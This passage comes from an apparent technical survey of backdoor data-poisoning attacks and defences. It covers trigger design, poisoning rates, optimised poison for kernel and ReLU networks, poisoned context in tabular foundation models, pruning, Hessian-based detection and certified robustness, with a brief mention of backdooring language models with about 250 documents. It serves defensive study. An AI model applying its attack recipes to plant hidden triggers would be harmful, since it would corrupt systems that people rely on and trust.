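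Bachl and colleagues tested this on random forests of 100 trees that detect attacks in network traffic. Their trigger changed the time-to-live value (TTL), a number in each packet's header, by 1 in the first packet of a connection. The TTL is normally the same for all packets in a connection, so the change gave the TTL a small but non-zero standard deviation. Before pruning, the trigger worked every time on both datasets.

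On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, pruning reduced the trigger's success rate to nearly zero. Accuracy stayed above 99% even after pruning removed 90% of the leaves, and the method worked even with 1% of the original validation data. On CIC-IDS-2017, the trigger still succeeded about 30% of the time. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to normal traffic with a varying TTL. The TTL varied in 965 connections in that dataset but in only 7 in UNSW-NB15, so clean data may reach some of the leaves that the backdoor uses.

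An attacker could exploit this. Severi and colleagues built triggers from feature values found together in harmless software, and these would probably survive pruning better than a trigger with an impossible value.

Neuron pruning failed completely on a fully connected network trained on the same traffic. Most of its neurons responded to both the trigger and ordinary traffic. Further training on clean data didn't remove the backdoor either, at least not with less computation than training a new model.

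Bachl and colleagues also used partial dependence plots, which work with any model. The defender sets one feature to the same value in every example, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. In the backdoored network's plot, the average prediction fell sharply towards "normal traffic" at small TTL deviations, for no apparent reason. But the models also depended strongly on the average TTL, because of differences between attack and normal traffic in the datasets rather than a planted backdoor. A defender needs to know the subject well to interpret the plots, and a plot of one feature can miss a trigger that needs several features at once.

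*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) automates part of this search. Its method calculates how much each feature contributed to each "benign" prediction of a neural intrusion detector, then clusters the predictions by these contributions. The trigger was a maximum TTL of 66, whereas clean values ranged from 62 to 64. One cluster contained 3,233 connections, all with a maximum TTL of 66, while only three of the 38,642 connections in the other cluster had that value. The same approach could work on classical models, since SHAP calculates contributions for boosted trees, and a feature's contribution in a linear model is its weight times its value.

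### What filtering and robust training can achieve

Manoj and Blum ask what a defender could achieve in principle, again assuming that some classifier labels all clean data correctly. Their first result, mentioned earlier, concerns linear classifiers with limited weights. Suppose the best boundary is at least 3 away from every clean input. Weights of length 1/3 can then give every clean example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. With weights no longer than that, a trigger of length 3 can change a score by at most 1. Triggered spam therefore scores at most 0 and cannot reach the +1 that its false label requires.

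Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough clean and poisoned examples, no permitted weights fit the whole training set. The number needed of each kind follows the norm-based bound given earlier, with the squared norm replaced by R²/margin², where R is the maximum length of a clean input. A defender who sees this failure can tell that something is wrong, but a single accidental labelling mistake can cause the same failure, and the defender has to know the margin of the clean data. By the same calculation, a trigger at least twice as long as the margin may let permitted weights fit all the examples.

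The second result uses adversarial training, which minimises the robust loss, the share of training examples that the model gets wrong under at least one permitted trigger. A robust spam filter must recognise spam with or without the trigger, so it disagrees with the labels on the planted messages, which are spam labelled as legitimate. If 5% of the training set is poisoned, the lowest robust loss is therefore about 5%, whereas it would be 0 on clean data. If the loss is high, the defender should reject the dataset. If the loss is low and there is enough data, the trained model is robust to every permitted trigger, including the attacker's.

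The defender has to know which triggers are possible and be able to minimise the robust loss. The loss must also have a finite VC dimension. For a linear SVM and added triggers of length up to ε, the worst trigger simply changes the hinge loss to

max(0, 1 − yf(x) + ε‖w‖)

which keeps the training problem convex. In Manoj and Blum's trial on MNIST, the robust training loss rose with the poisoning rate, as predicted. Models with a low robust loss in training also had a low one on test data.

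They also prove that filtering out poison and learning a robust model are nearly equivalent problems:

- A good filter yields a robust model if at most one third of the training set is poisoned. The filter has to keep nearly all the clean examples and leave a dataset with a low robust loss.
- A robust learner yields a good filter if at most one sixth is poisoned. The learner has to tolerate twice the actual share of poison.

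The factor of two could come from splitting the data, as in the following simple filter. Suppose 200 of 1,200 emails are poisoned. The defender splits the emails into two halves, trains a robust model on one, and deletes every email in the other that the model misclassifies. If all 200 poisoned emails happen to be in the training half, they make up a third of it, twice their share of the full set.

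This equivalence is about how much data the defender needs. It extends to computing time only if the robust loss is easy to minimise, as it is for linear classifiers and added triggers of limited length.

A more practical filter, iterative trimmed loss minimisation, repeatedly trains a model and keeps only the examples with the lowest loss. It doesn't use the model's internals, so it can run on an SVM. However, it depends on poisoned examples having a higher loss than clean ones, and an RBF SVM with a large γ and a large C can fit every poisoned example with zero hinge loss.

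Defenders who catch some triggered inputs can also try to reconstruct the trigger rule from them. Kaneko argues that if training can install a rule from mislabelled examples, the same training procedure can be used to learn it, so a defender with full access to the model can reconstruct the rule from as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used. The difficulty is collecting those examples. Kaneko's experiments used language models, but the argument isn't specific to them.

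### A signature in the input Hessian

The input Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input features. Its top eigenvector is the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. Granziol proves that this direction lines up with the trigger when the poison is strong enough. Like the kernel ridge theorem described earlier, the proof assumes that a tight cluster of poisoned examples dominates the model near the trigger. The poison then contributes

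R × (shift in the score)²

to the top eigenvalue, where R depends on the kernel. While the poisoned examples are few, doubling their number doubles the shift and quadruples this signature. A weak backdoor can therefore work before its signature rises above the curvature of the clean model.

In a linear model, the gradient of the score is the weight vector w at every input, so a defender can inspect the weights directly. R doesn't vanish when a triggered input is close to the planted examples. At the planted point itself, R is 1 divided by the point's squared length, so a long trigger leaves a weaker signature than a short one with the same effect.

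For an RBF kernel, R is the factor 4γ²r² given earlier, where r is the distance from the triggered input to the planted cluster. When r is small, the trigger works but R is almost zero. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime. The next table applies the formula to a triggered image at distance 10 from the cluster.

| γ | Similarity to the cluster | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.0001 |
| 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
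| 0.05 | 0.007 | 1 |

With the widest kernel, the planted images strongly affect the new image but leave almost no signature. The signature would be strong with the narrowest kernel, but the planted images would barely affect the new image. A clean model with a wide kernel may also have low curvature, so R alone doesn't determine whether a defender would notice the attack. A wide kernel also makes a short trigger harder to learn.

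Granziol tested the nonlinear theory on 110-layer image networks, not on kernel models. As the poisoning rate rose, the trigger became effective before it was visible in the top eigenvector. Checking only that eigenvector can also miss a signature that is visible in a lower one. In one set of CIFAR-10 runs, the trigger matched the third eigenvector best at 0.8% poisoning, the second at 1% and the first only at 2%. A trigger that slightly warped the whole image left a grid pattern in the top eigenvector at 0.1% poisoning, although the warping was hard to see in the images.

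The check doesn't work for decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers because their predictions are constant within regions of the input space, so their input gradients are zero almost everywhere.

### The cost of penalising input gradients

Granziol's defence, the input-gradient penalty mentioned earlier, adds κ/2 times the average squared input gradient of the loss to the training objective. The table shows results for the image networks at 2% poisoning, with random cropping and flipping of the training images. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

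| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 epochs, the strongest penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy was almost 6 points lower than with the weakest. Training for longer recovered about 4 of those points but also brought back most of the backdoor. Granziol concludes that longer training improves the trade-off, but the evidence is mixed. At an attack success rate of about 82%, longer training gave 1.4 points more accuracy, but at about 71% it gave no improvement.

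### Detection from labels alone

*AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) is designed for defenders who can't see a model's gradients or training data. It uses only the labels that the model returns and a small set of clean inputs. For each class, it searches for a small change that pushes inputs into that class. In a backdoored model, the change tends to concentrate on the trigger's pixels, so a class is suspicious if its change has an unusually high peak. On neural networks, the method's overall accuracy was at least 86.7%.

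Guo and colleagues also prove that this concentration occurs in linear regression and RBF kernel regression. The method therefore applies to classical models in principle, but the proofs concern the case where the number of poisoned examples grows without limit, whereas a stealthy attack uses few. The method also finds the suspicious class by comparing it with the others, and the two classes used in most SVM experiments are too few for this comparison.

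### Certificates from counting votes

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits could have changed a particular prediction. Nearest-neighbour classifiers have an especially simple one, given by Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. In the worst case, each poisoned example removes one vote from the winning class and gives it to the runner-up. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the prediction is safe from

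⌈(a − b)/2⌉ − 1

poisoned examples, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. (If ties go to the winner, add 1 to a − b first.) For example, with k = 11 the nearest neighbours of a triggered spam message might be nine spam and two legitimate messages.

| Poisoned examples | Votes for spam, worst case | Votes for "not spam" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 | Spam |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | Spam |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | Not spam |

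The formula gives ⌈7/2⌉ − 1 = 3, as in the table. The proof holds whatever features and labels the attacker chooses, so it covers every trigger. But the defender must count the votes for the message with its trigger attached. If the trigger alone moves the message close to legitimate mail, the prediction is wrong, and the certificate guarantees only that it is stable.

Certifying against many poisoned examples requires a large k. Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At that k, with two classes, the winning class would need about 70% of the votes to withstand 1,000 poisoned examples. Increasing k let the guarantees hold against more poisoned examples, but lowered accuracy when there was no attack.

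A variant that counts all neighbours within a fixed distance did better against large numbers of poisoned examples. One reason is that the same poisoned examples may be able to flip either of two predictions but not both. With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, its certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than that of bagging and 40.8% higher than that of deep partition aggregation, which trains a separate model on each part of the data and combines their predictions by voting. These figures are for attacks without a trigger, but the backdoor results were similar.

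Deep partition aggregation also works with classical models, despite its name. Suppose 50 SVMs, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote 40 to 10 for "spam". The prediction is then guaranteed to stay the same even if 14 of the SVMs are corrupted. An inserted email affects one SVM and an altered email can affect two, so the guarantee covers up to 14 insertions or 7 alterations. The drawback is that each SVM learns from only 2% of the data.

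### Certificates from added noise

Weber and colleagues limit the size of the trigger as well as the number of poisoned examples. Their method adds random noise to the training inputs, trains many models on different noisy copies, and takes a vote. If r examples contain the same trigger, the prediction is safe from any trigger shorter than

σ/(2√r) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two classes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, this is 0.64/√r. It covers up to 41 examples with a trigger of length 0.1, the length used in the experiments. A white 3×3 square has length 3, so the certificate wouldn't cover even one.

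For nearest neighbours, Weber and colleagues calculate the vote shares exactly instead of training many noisy models. With three neighbours, this took about 2.5 seconds per input. On Spambase, they certified 33% to 42% of the triggered emails that had fooled the ordinary classifier, while clean accuracy fell from 98.7% to 98.4%. On raw MNIST images, they certified less than 2%. The guarantee covers only the trigger, and they note that flipped labels can still harm the model.

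### Certificates for support vector machines

A poisoned example can change every coefficient in an SVM, so counting votes isn't enough. Gosch and colleagues instead search for the worst SVM an attacker could produce within a given budget.

A worked example with two training messages shows the idea. Take an RBF SVM without an offset and with C = 1, trained on one legitimate message and one spam message. Both coefficients are at the cap, whatever the distance between the messages, so a new message gets the label of whichever one is closer. Suppose a new spam message is at distance 1 from the stored spam and 2 from the legitimate message. The attacker may move the stored spam by up to δ and add a trigger of length up to δ to the new message. In the worst case, the distances become 1 + 2δ and 2 − δ. The prediction is therefore certified if

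1 + 2δ < 2 − δ

which means for any δ below 1/3.

In larger problems, the poison also changes the coefficients. Gosch and colleagues write the conditions for an optimal SVM as constraints, with two yes-or-no variables per training example to record whether its coefficient is 0, at the cap or in between. The attacker's budget sets a lower and an upper limit for each kernel value. A solver then finds the test score least favourable to the original prediction. If that score has the same sign as the original, the prediction is certified. Because each kernel value is limited separately, the solver's search may include combinations of values that no real attack could produce, so some safe predictions are not certified.

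With m labelled examples, the problem has (m + 1)² + 5m variables, of which 2m are binary. The experiments on two-class citation and Wikipedia graphs used 20 labelled examples, which gives 541 variables. The 1,500 training images in Cinà and colleagues' SVM experiments would give about 2.3 million. Gosch and colleagues used neural tangent kernels, so their certificates also hold for infinitely wide networks and, with high probability, for sufficiently wide finite ones. The method can be applied to another kernel by replacing the bounds on the kernel values with bounds for that kernel.

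This certificate allows the attacker to change features but not labels, so it doesn't cover an ordinary backdoor with mislabelled examples. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) covers attacks that change only labels. Flipping labels leaves the kernel values unchanged, so the method can certify the SVM exactly. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) extends exact certification to voting ensembles. For linear classifiers, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies label changes that flip a chosen prediction without a trigger.

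Other recent work is less specific to SVMs. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the effect of poisoning on models trained by gradient descent. Its certificates are valid, but it can fail to certify predictions that are safe. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to certify those predictions too. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses backdoors directly with training that limits how much any single example can influence the model.

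## How classical models and neural networks differ

Classical models and neural networks differ in how a user can limit what they learn, in which triggers they recognise, and in how well theory predicts the result. In the table, "proved" means a theorem or short derivation under stated assumptions, "measured" means an experiment, and "inferred" means reasoning without a direct test. Where a row has two labels, the first is for classical models.

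| Point of comparison | Classical models | Neural networks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for longer | Convex models approach the same solution | Can strengthen the backdoor | Proved; measured |
| Patch in a new position | Little or no effect in linear and RBF models on pixels | Can work if the patch also moved in training | Proved in simple cases; measured |
| One added trigger that swaps two classes | Impossible for linear models, possible for RBF kernels and trees | Possible | Proved; measured |
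| Influence functions | Accurate for small changes if the loss is smooth | Often inaccurate | Proved; measured |
| Trigger length if poison becomes 100 times rarer | 10 times longer in a linear model | 3.2 times longer with one learned squared feature | Proved for simplified models |
| Backdoor in a feature network | An SVM trained on its features inherits it | The network contains it | Inferred; measured |
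| Backdoor without any training | Nearest neighbours | Tabular foundation models | Measured for both |

### Training time as a capacity setting

A convex model has an explicit penalty λ and a single best solution, so running the optimiser for longer only brings the weights closer to that solution. Neural network training usually stops after a set number of epochs, and that number affects how much the network learns.

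In linear regression, limiting training time can act like λ. If all weights start at zero, training moves down the gradient of half the average squared error, and the features are uncorrelated, then the weight along a direction with variance s reaches a share 1 − exp(−st) of its final value after time t. At t = 1, that share is 63% for a direction with variance 1 but only 22% for a faint trigger with variance 0.25. By t = 10, the trigger's share has risen to 92%. Stopping early therefore limits the faint trigger's weight much as ridge regression with λ = 1 did in the earlier example, where the shares were 50% and 20%.

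Cinà and colleagues tested how training time affects two pretrained image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. They fine-tuned both on all ten Imagenette classes. As in the SVM experiments, each class had its own trigger.

| Poisoning rate | Epochs | ResNet-18, attack success | ResNet-18, clean accuracy | ResNet-50, attack success | ResNet-50, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 42% | 96% | 72% | 98% |
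| 5% | 50 | 53% | 97% | 81% | 99% |
| 15% | 10 | 88% | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| 15% | 50 | 89% | 97% | 95% | 99% |

Longer training raised attack success by 9 to 11 percentage points at 5% poisoning, but by less than one point at 15%. The larger network added about 30 points at 5%. Both changes also improved clean accuracy, so a user who compared models only on clean accuracy would choose the more vulnerable one.

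None of these settings resisted the trigger as well as the strongly regularised SVMs did. The comparison is rough, though. The poisoned images were split among ten triggers, so at a 5% poisoning rate each trigger appeared in only about 0.5% of the training images. ResNet-50 has more layers than ResNet-18 as well as more neurons, so the results don't isolate the effect of width.

The backdoor learning slope barely distinguishes these networks. It ranged only from 0.9955 to 0.9992 when estimated from a model in which the poison had 1% of its normal weight. The differences are clearer when the slopes are converted back into losses. After 10 epochs, the 1% weight was enough to produce about a fifth of the total fall in the loss on triggered images. After 50 epochs, it produced roughly half to three quarters of the fall. Extra training thus helped the networks learn from poison that had very little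 weight in the loss.

### Influence functions

Cinà and colleagues had to retrain the networks to estimate the slope because the influence functions they used for SVMs are unstable for deep networks. For a smooth convex loss with a penalty on the weights, influence functions are exact for very small changes. *IMU* (2025) cites a broad empirical study in which Basu and colleagues found that influence functions often failed to predict the effect of retraining deep networks. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) adds that the estimates depend on the hyperparameters and on how the user approximates the Hessian.

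*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists three causes identified by Bae and colleagues:

- The random starting weights can affect the retrained network more than the change in the data does.
- Users often add a constant to the Hessian so that they can invert it, which has the same effect as extra regularisation and answers a slightly different question.
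- The formula assumes that training has converged, but users often stop earlier.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still considers influence functions a useful diagnostic for networks, for example for finding training images that may explain a mistake. Even for convex models, influence functions describe only the start of the learning curve. In the earlier example with bare triggers and λ = 0.1, the slope was −10. Extending that slope in a straight line gives a loss of −9 at full weight, but the actual loss was 0.

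### Triggers that move or depend on the image

A linear model gives no weight to pixels that are black in every training image. If the poisoned training images contain the patch only in the lower right corner, the patch has no effect when the attacker moves it to a corner that was always black.

Planting the patch in many positions helps a linear model detect some patterns but not others. It does not help with an added checkerboard of brighter and darker pixels whose values sum to zero, if the pattern wraps around the edges of the image. Averaged over all positions, the checkerboard changes the model's score by the sum of its values times the average pixel weight. This product is zero, so no linear model can give the checkerboard a higher score at every position. A linear model could detect a white square anywhere by adding up the brightness of the whole image, but it would then confuse bright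 images with triggered ones.

An RBF SVM on pixels has a similar problem. In the kernel ridge example with almost no regularisation, a message scored −1 and its triggered copy +1. If the example is an image instead, and the patch moves from one black area to another without overlapping its old position, the image is √2 trigger lengths from its planted copy but only one from the clean original. It scores −b, the same as in a model without poison.

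Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, so they can detect a patch in any position. One of Hayase and Oh's triggers for such networks was a 3×3 checkered patch placed at random positions. Granziol trained image networks with random cropping and flipping, which also moves the trigger. The backdoor still worked, and the trigger's pattern appeared in the top eigenvector of the input Hessian, though not always in its original place.

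Networks can also learn triggers that change each image differently, such as the slight warping that Granziol tested. Warping replaces each pixel with a mixture of its neighbours, so its effect on a linear model's score depends on the image. The average change in score equals the change for the average training image. Averages of varied photographs are blurry and hardly change when warped, so a linear model on pixels would probably learn this trigger poorly, though none of the work discussed here tested this.

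### Learned features and frozen features

An RBF kernel on pixels leaves triggered images as far apart as their originals, whereas a neural network can bring them closer together. Granziol poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, with class 0 as the target, and examined the features that the network passes to its final layer. The average features of the other nine classes were 5.1 to 6.2 away from the class 0 average, but only 1.1 to 1.8 away when their images carried the trigger. The trigger also reduced the spread of features within each class.

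This supports the tight-cluster assumption in Granziol's kernel theory, which roughly holds for the network's features. When the pixels were plotted along their two directions of greatest variance, triggered images did not separate from clean images of the same class.

An SVM trained on the features of a frozen network can learn a trigger only through the trigger's effect on those features. In Cinà and colleagues' experiments, AlexNet had learned its features before the attack, so it had not been trained to group the triggered images together. A trigger patch may still work when moved to another part of the image, because the features come from a convolutional network.

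An attacker can instead poison the feature network itself. In Granziol's poisoned network, triggered images ended up about as close to the class 0 average as clean class 0 images were. An SVM trained on those features would therefore probably put triggered images in class 0 even if its own training data were all clean, and checking that data would not reveal the backdoor. Cinà and colleagues note that backdoors in downloaded networks usually survive further training by the user.

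### Wide networks as kernel machines

A very wide network can fit its training data with only tiny changes to each weight, which researchers call lazy training. The network's features stay almost fixed, so it behaves like a linear model whose features φ(x) are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight. The inner product φ(x)·φ(x′) is the neural tangent kernel. In the limit of infinite width, training with squared loss gives the same predictions as kernel regression with this kernel.

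Hayase and Oh used the kernel to design poisoned images for an ordinary network of finite width. They first trained the network on clean photographs of trucks and deer and computed the kernel from its trained weights. They then added the trigger, a faint pattern of vertical stripes, to each training image and picked the images that most improved the attack on the kernel model. Finally, they adjusted their pixels to improve the attack further. Because the kernel model has an exact formula for its predictions, they could do this without retraining the network at every step.

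| Planted images | Optimised, success on the kernel model | Optimised, success on the network | Ordinary triggered images, success on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 11% | 6% |
| 3 | 93% | 35% | 8% |
| 10 | 95% | 72% | 21% |
| 30 | 96% | 91% | 50% |

Without any poison, the trigger fooled the network 5.5% of the time. The attacker needed 300 ordinary triggered images to reach 89%. The kernel was therefore very useful for designing the attack, but it greatly overestimated how well one or three images would work.

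The attack's success against the neural network also depended on the choice of kernel. Ten optimised images had a success rate of only 11% when Hayase and Oh computed the kernel from the network's random starting weights, and 23% when they used the infinite-width kernel. In both cases the attack worked on the kernel model but failed to transfer to the network. The kernel approximated the network well enough only after the network had learned features from clean images.

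The optimisation usually made the trigger fainter in the planted images than at test time. As in the earlier linear examples, this can help the attack because the model has to give a fainter training trigger more weight, if regularisation allows it.

An attacker who knew only a quarter of the data still succeeded 73% of the time with ten images, compared with 96% for one who knew all of it. The 96% doesn't match the 72% that Hayase and Oh report elsewhere for ten images, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

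Linear and kernel theory has predicted trends in deep networks better than it has predicted exact attack success rates. For example, attack success on Flynn and colleagues' ResNet-18 rose and then fell as the training trigger grew stronger, as the theory predicted.

### One poisoned sample in a ReLU network

Peinemann and colleagues prove that their single-sample attack on linear models extends to networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

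The first part shows that the network eventually gives the planted point xₚ a score above 1 − φ, where φ is a small tolerance, if the vector xₚ is long enough. It assumes normally distributed random starting weights, squared loss, idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and layers wide enough for the complexity of the data. It also assumes that the weights stay within a known distance of their starting values. This is roughly lazy training, the setting where Peinemann and colleagues say their results are most relevant.

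The second part concerns the test-time patch αxₚ. It uses the fact that a ReLU network without offsets doubles its output when its input doubles. If no clean input is longer than R, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance near xₚ, then

f(x + αxₚ) = α f(xₚ + x/α) ≥ α(1 − φ) − LR

The triggered input therefore gets the attacker's class once α is at least LR/(1 − φ), provided that the limit L holds within a distance R/α of xₚ. With R = 0.9, L = 2 and φ = 0.1, this condition requires a patch at least twice as long as the planted point. The attacker has to know L, which is much harder to obtain than the information needed for the linear attack.

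The doubling property also means that even a clean network gives any input with a long enough patch the same class as the patch alone, which may already be the attacker's class. A comparison with an unpoisoned network is therefore essential, and Peinemann and colleagues include one in their plots.

In tests of the attack on two-class versions of MNIST, Covertype and CIFAR-10, one planted sample was enough to make networks with three or five hidden layers give the attacker's label to every patched test input. On CIFAR-10, the planted sample was no longer than the longest clean image, but the patch was about four times as long, too long for any valid image to contain.

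### Does feature learning make backdoors easier?

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, ask how much longer the trigger must be when the poison becomes rarer. They assume two normally distributed classes with the same covariance. The attacker takes a share q of one class, adds the trigger and changes the label, so the poisoning rate for the whole training set is q/2. The model is a single neuron with a squared term,

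f(x) = w·x + a(u·x)² + c

trained with squared loss on unlimited data. Without the squared term, it is a linear model. To represent feature learning, they set u to the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger.

Let A be the trigger's length in standard deviations of the clean data. When poison is rare, the linear model gives the trigger a weight proportional to qA. A triggered test input lies a distance A along the trigger's direction, so its score shifts in proportion to qA². The squared feature is about A² on triggered inputs and gets a coefficient proportional to qA², so it shifts the score in proportion to qA⁴.

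To keep the shift constant as q falls, A must grow as q^(−1/2) in the linear model but only as q^(−1/4) with the squared feature. The next table applies their formulas for rare poison to a clean model with 93% accuracy and an attack success rate of 90%.

| Share of the attacked class poisoned | Trigger length, linear | Trigger length, squared feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 11 |
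| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

In both models, clean accuracy falls only in proportion to q². When the poison is rare, attack success can't exceed about 98.5% in either model, because some variation in the clean data always keeps a few triggered inputs on the correct side of the decision boundary.

Fixing u in advance is a strong simplification, but Seddik and Seddik also trained it together with the other parameters. With 10% of the class poisoned, the learned u responded to the trigger 95% as strongly as the best possible direction when A was 4 and 64% as strongly when A was 16.

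The argument separates linear models from models with squared features more clearly than it separates classical models from neural networks. A degree-2 polynomial kernel already contains the square of every direction, including the trigger's, so with enough data and little regularisation it should follow the q^(−1/4) rule without learning any features. By the same reasoning, a cubic feature would give q^(−1/6). A network's advantage may be that it can find the useful feature with less data.

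The rule also doesn't explain why about 250 poisoned documents were enough for language models of different sizes, although Seddik and Seddik present it as a theoretical counterpart to that result. Under the rule, if the dataset grows tenfold and the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, the trigger must be 1.8 times longer. In a direction where the data doesn't vary, so that the standard deviation is zero, even a linear model can learn a short trigger from very little poison.

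The paper also mistakenly describes triggers as shorter in high-variance directions. Its own formula makes the required length proportional to the standard deviation, so triggers can be shorter in low-variance directions, as in the work by Wang, Flynn and their colleagues.

The tests only partly support the theory. For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Seddik and Seddik estimated the averages and covariance of two classes, then trained the neuron on artificial normal data with those values. The required trigger lengths closely followed the two predicted rules, but because the data were artificial, this doesn't test whether the rules hold for real images. At 1% poisoning on MNIST, they report 97% attack success for the model with the squared feature and 15% for the linear one. Clean accuracy was 97% and 85%, respectively, although the theory predicts almost no difference, so the two models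 must have differed in some other way too.

The most direct evidence comes from an ordinary network trained once with frozen features and once with learned features. A weaker trigger was enough to backdoor the version with learned features at every poisoning rate tested, on artificial data and on all three image datasets.

### Poisoned context without training

Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. The user supplies labelled rows, called the context, together with the row to classify, and the model makes a prediction without changing its weights. An attacker who can change some of the context rows can plant a backdoor even though the model is not trained on them.

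*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tested a backdoor attack on two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, with two datasets of network traffic. Each context had 2,000 rows. The attack poisoned rows by setting a few features to 10 standard deviations above their average and labelling them as benign. With 10 poisoned rows, the trigger made the models classify 96% to 100% of malicious traffic as benign. At a 20% poisoning rate on one dataset, both models still classified at least 99.8% of clean rows correctly.

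Wrong labels without a trigger had much less effect. On the same dataset, changing 5% of the labels in the context left clean accuracy at 99% or higher. In a separate test, the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context, and favoured those closest to the other class. This selection had no systematic effect, even when such rows made up 20% of the context.

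The closest classical counterpart to a tabular foundation model is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which also reads stored examples at prediction time. With a long enough trigger, 10 planted rows could outvote the clean rows among the k nearest neighbours for any k up to 19. A tabular foundation model doesn't count votes this way, so the vote-based certificate doesn't apply to it directly. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so the user can remove the backdoor by deleting the poisoned rows, without retraining.
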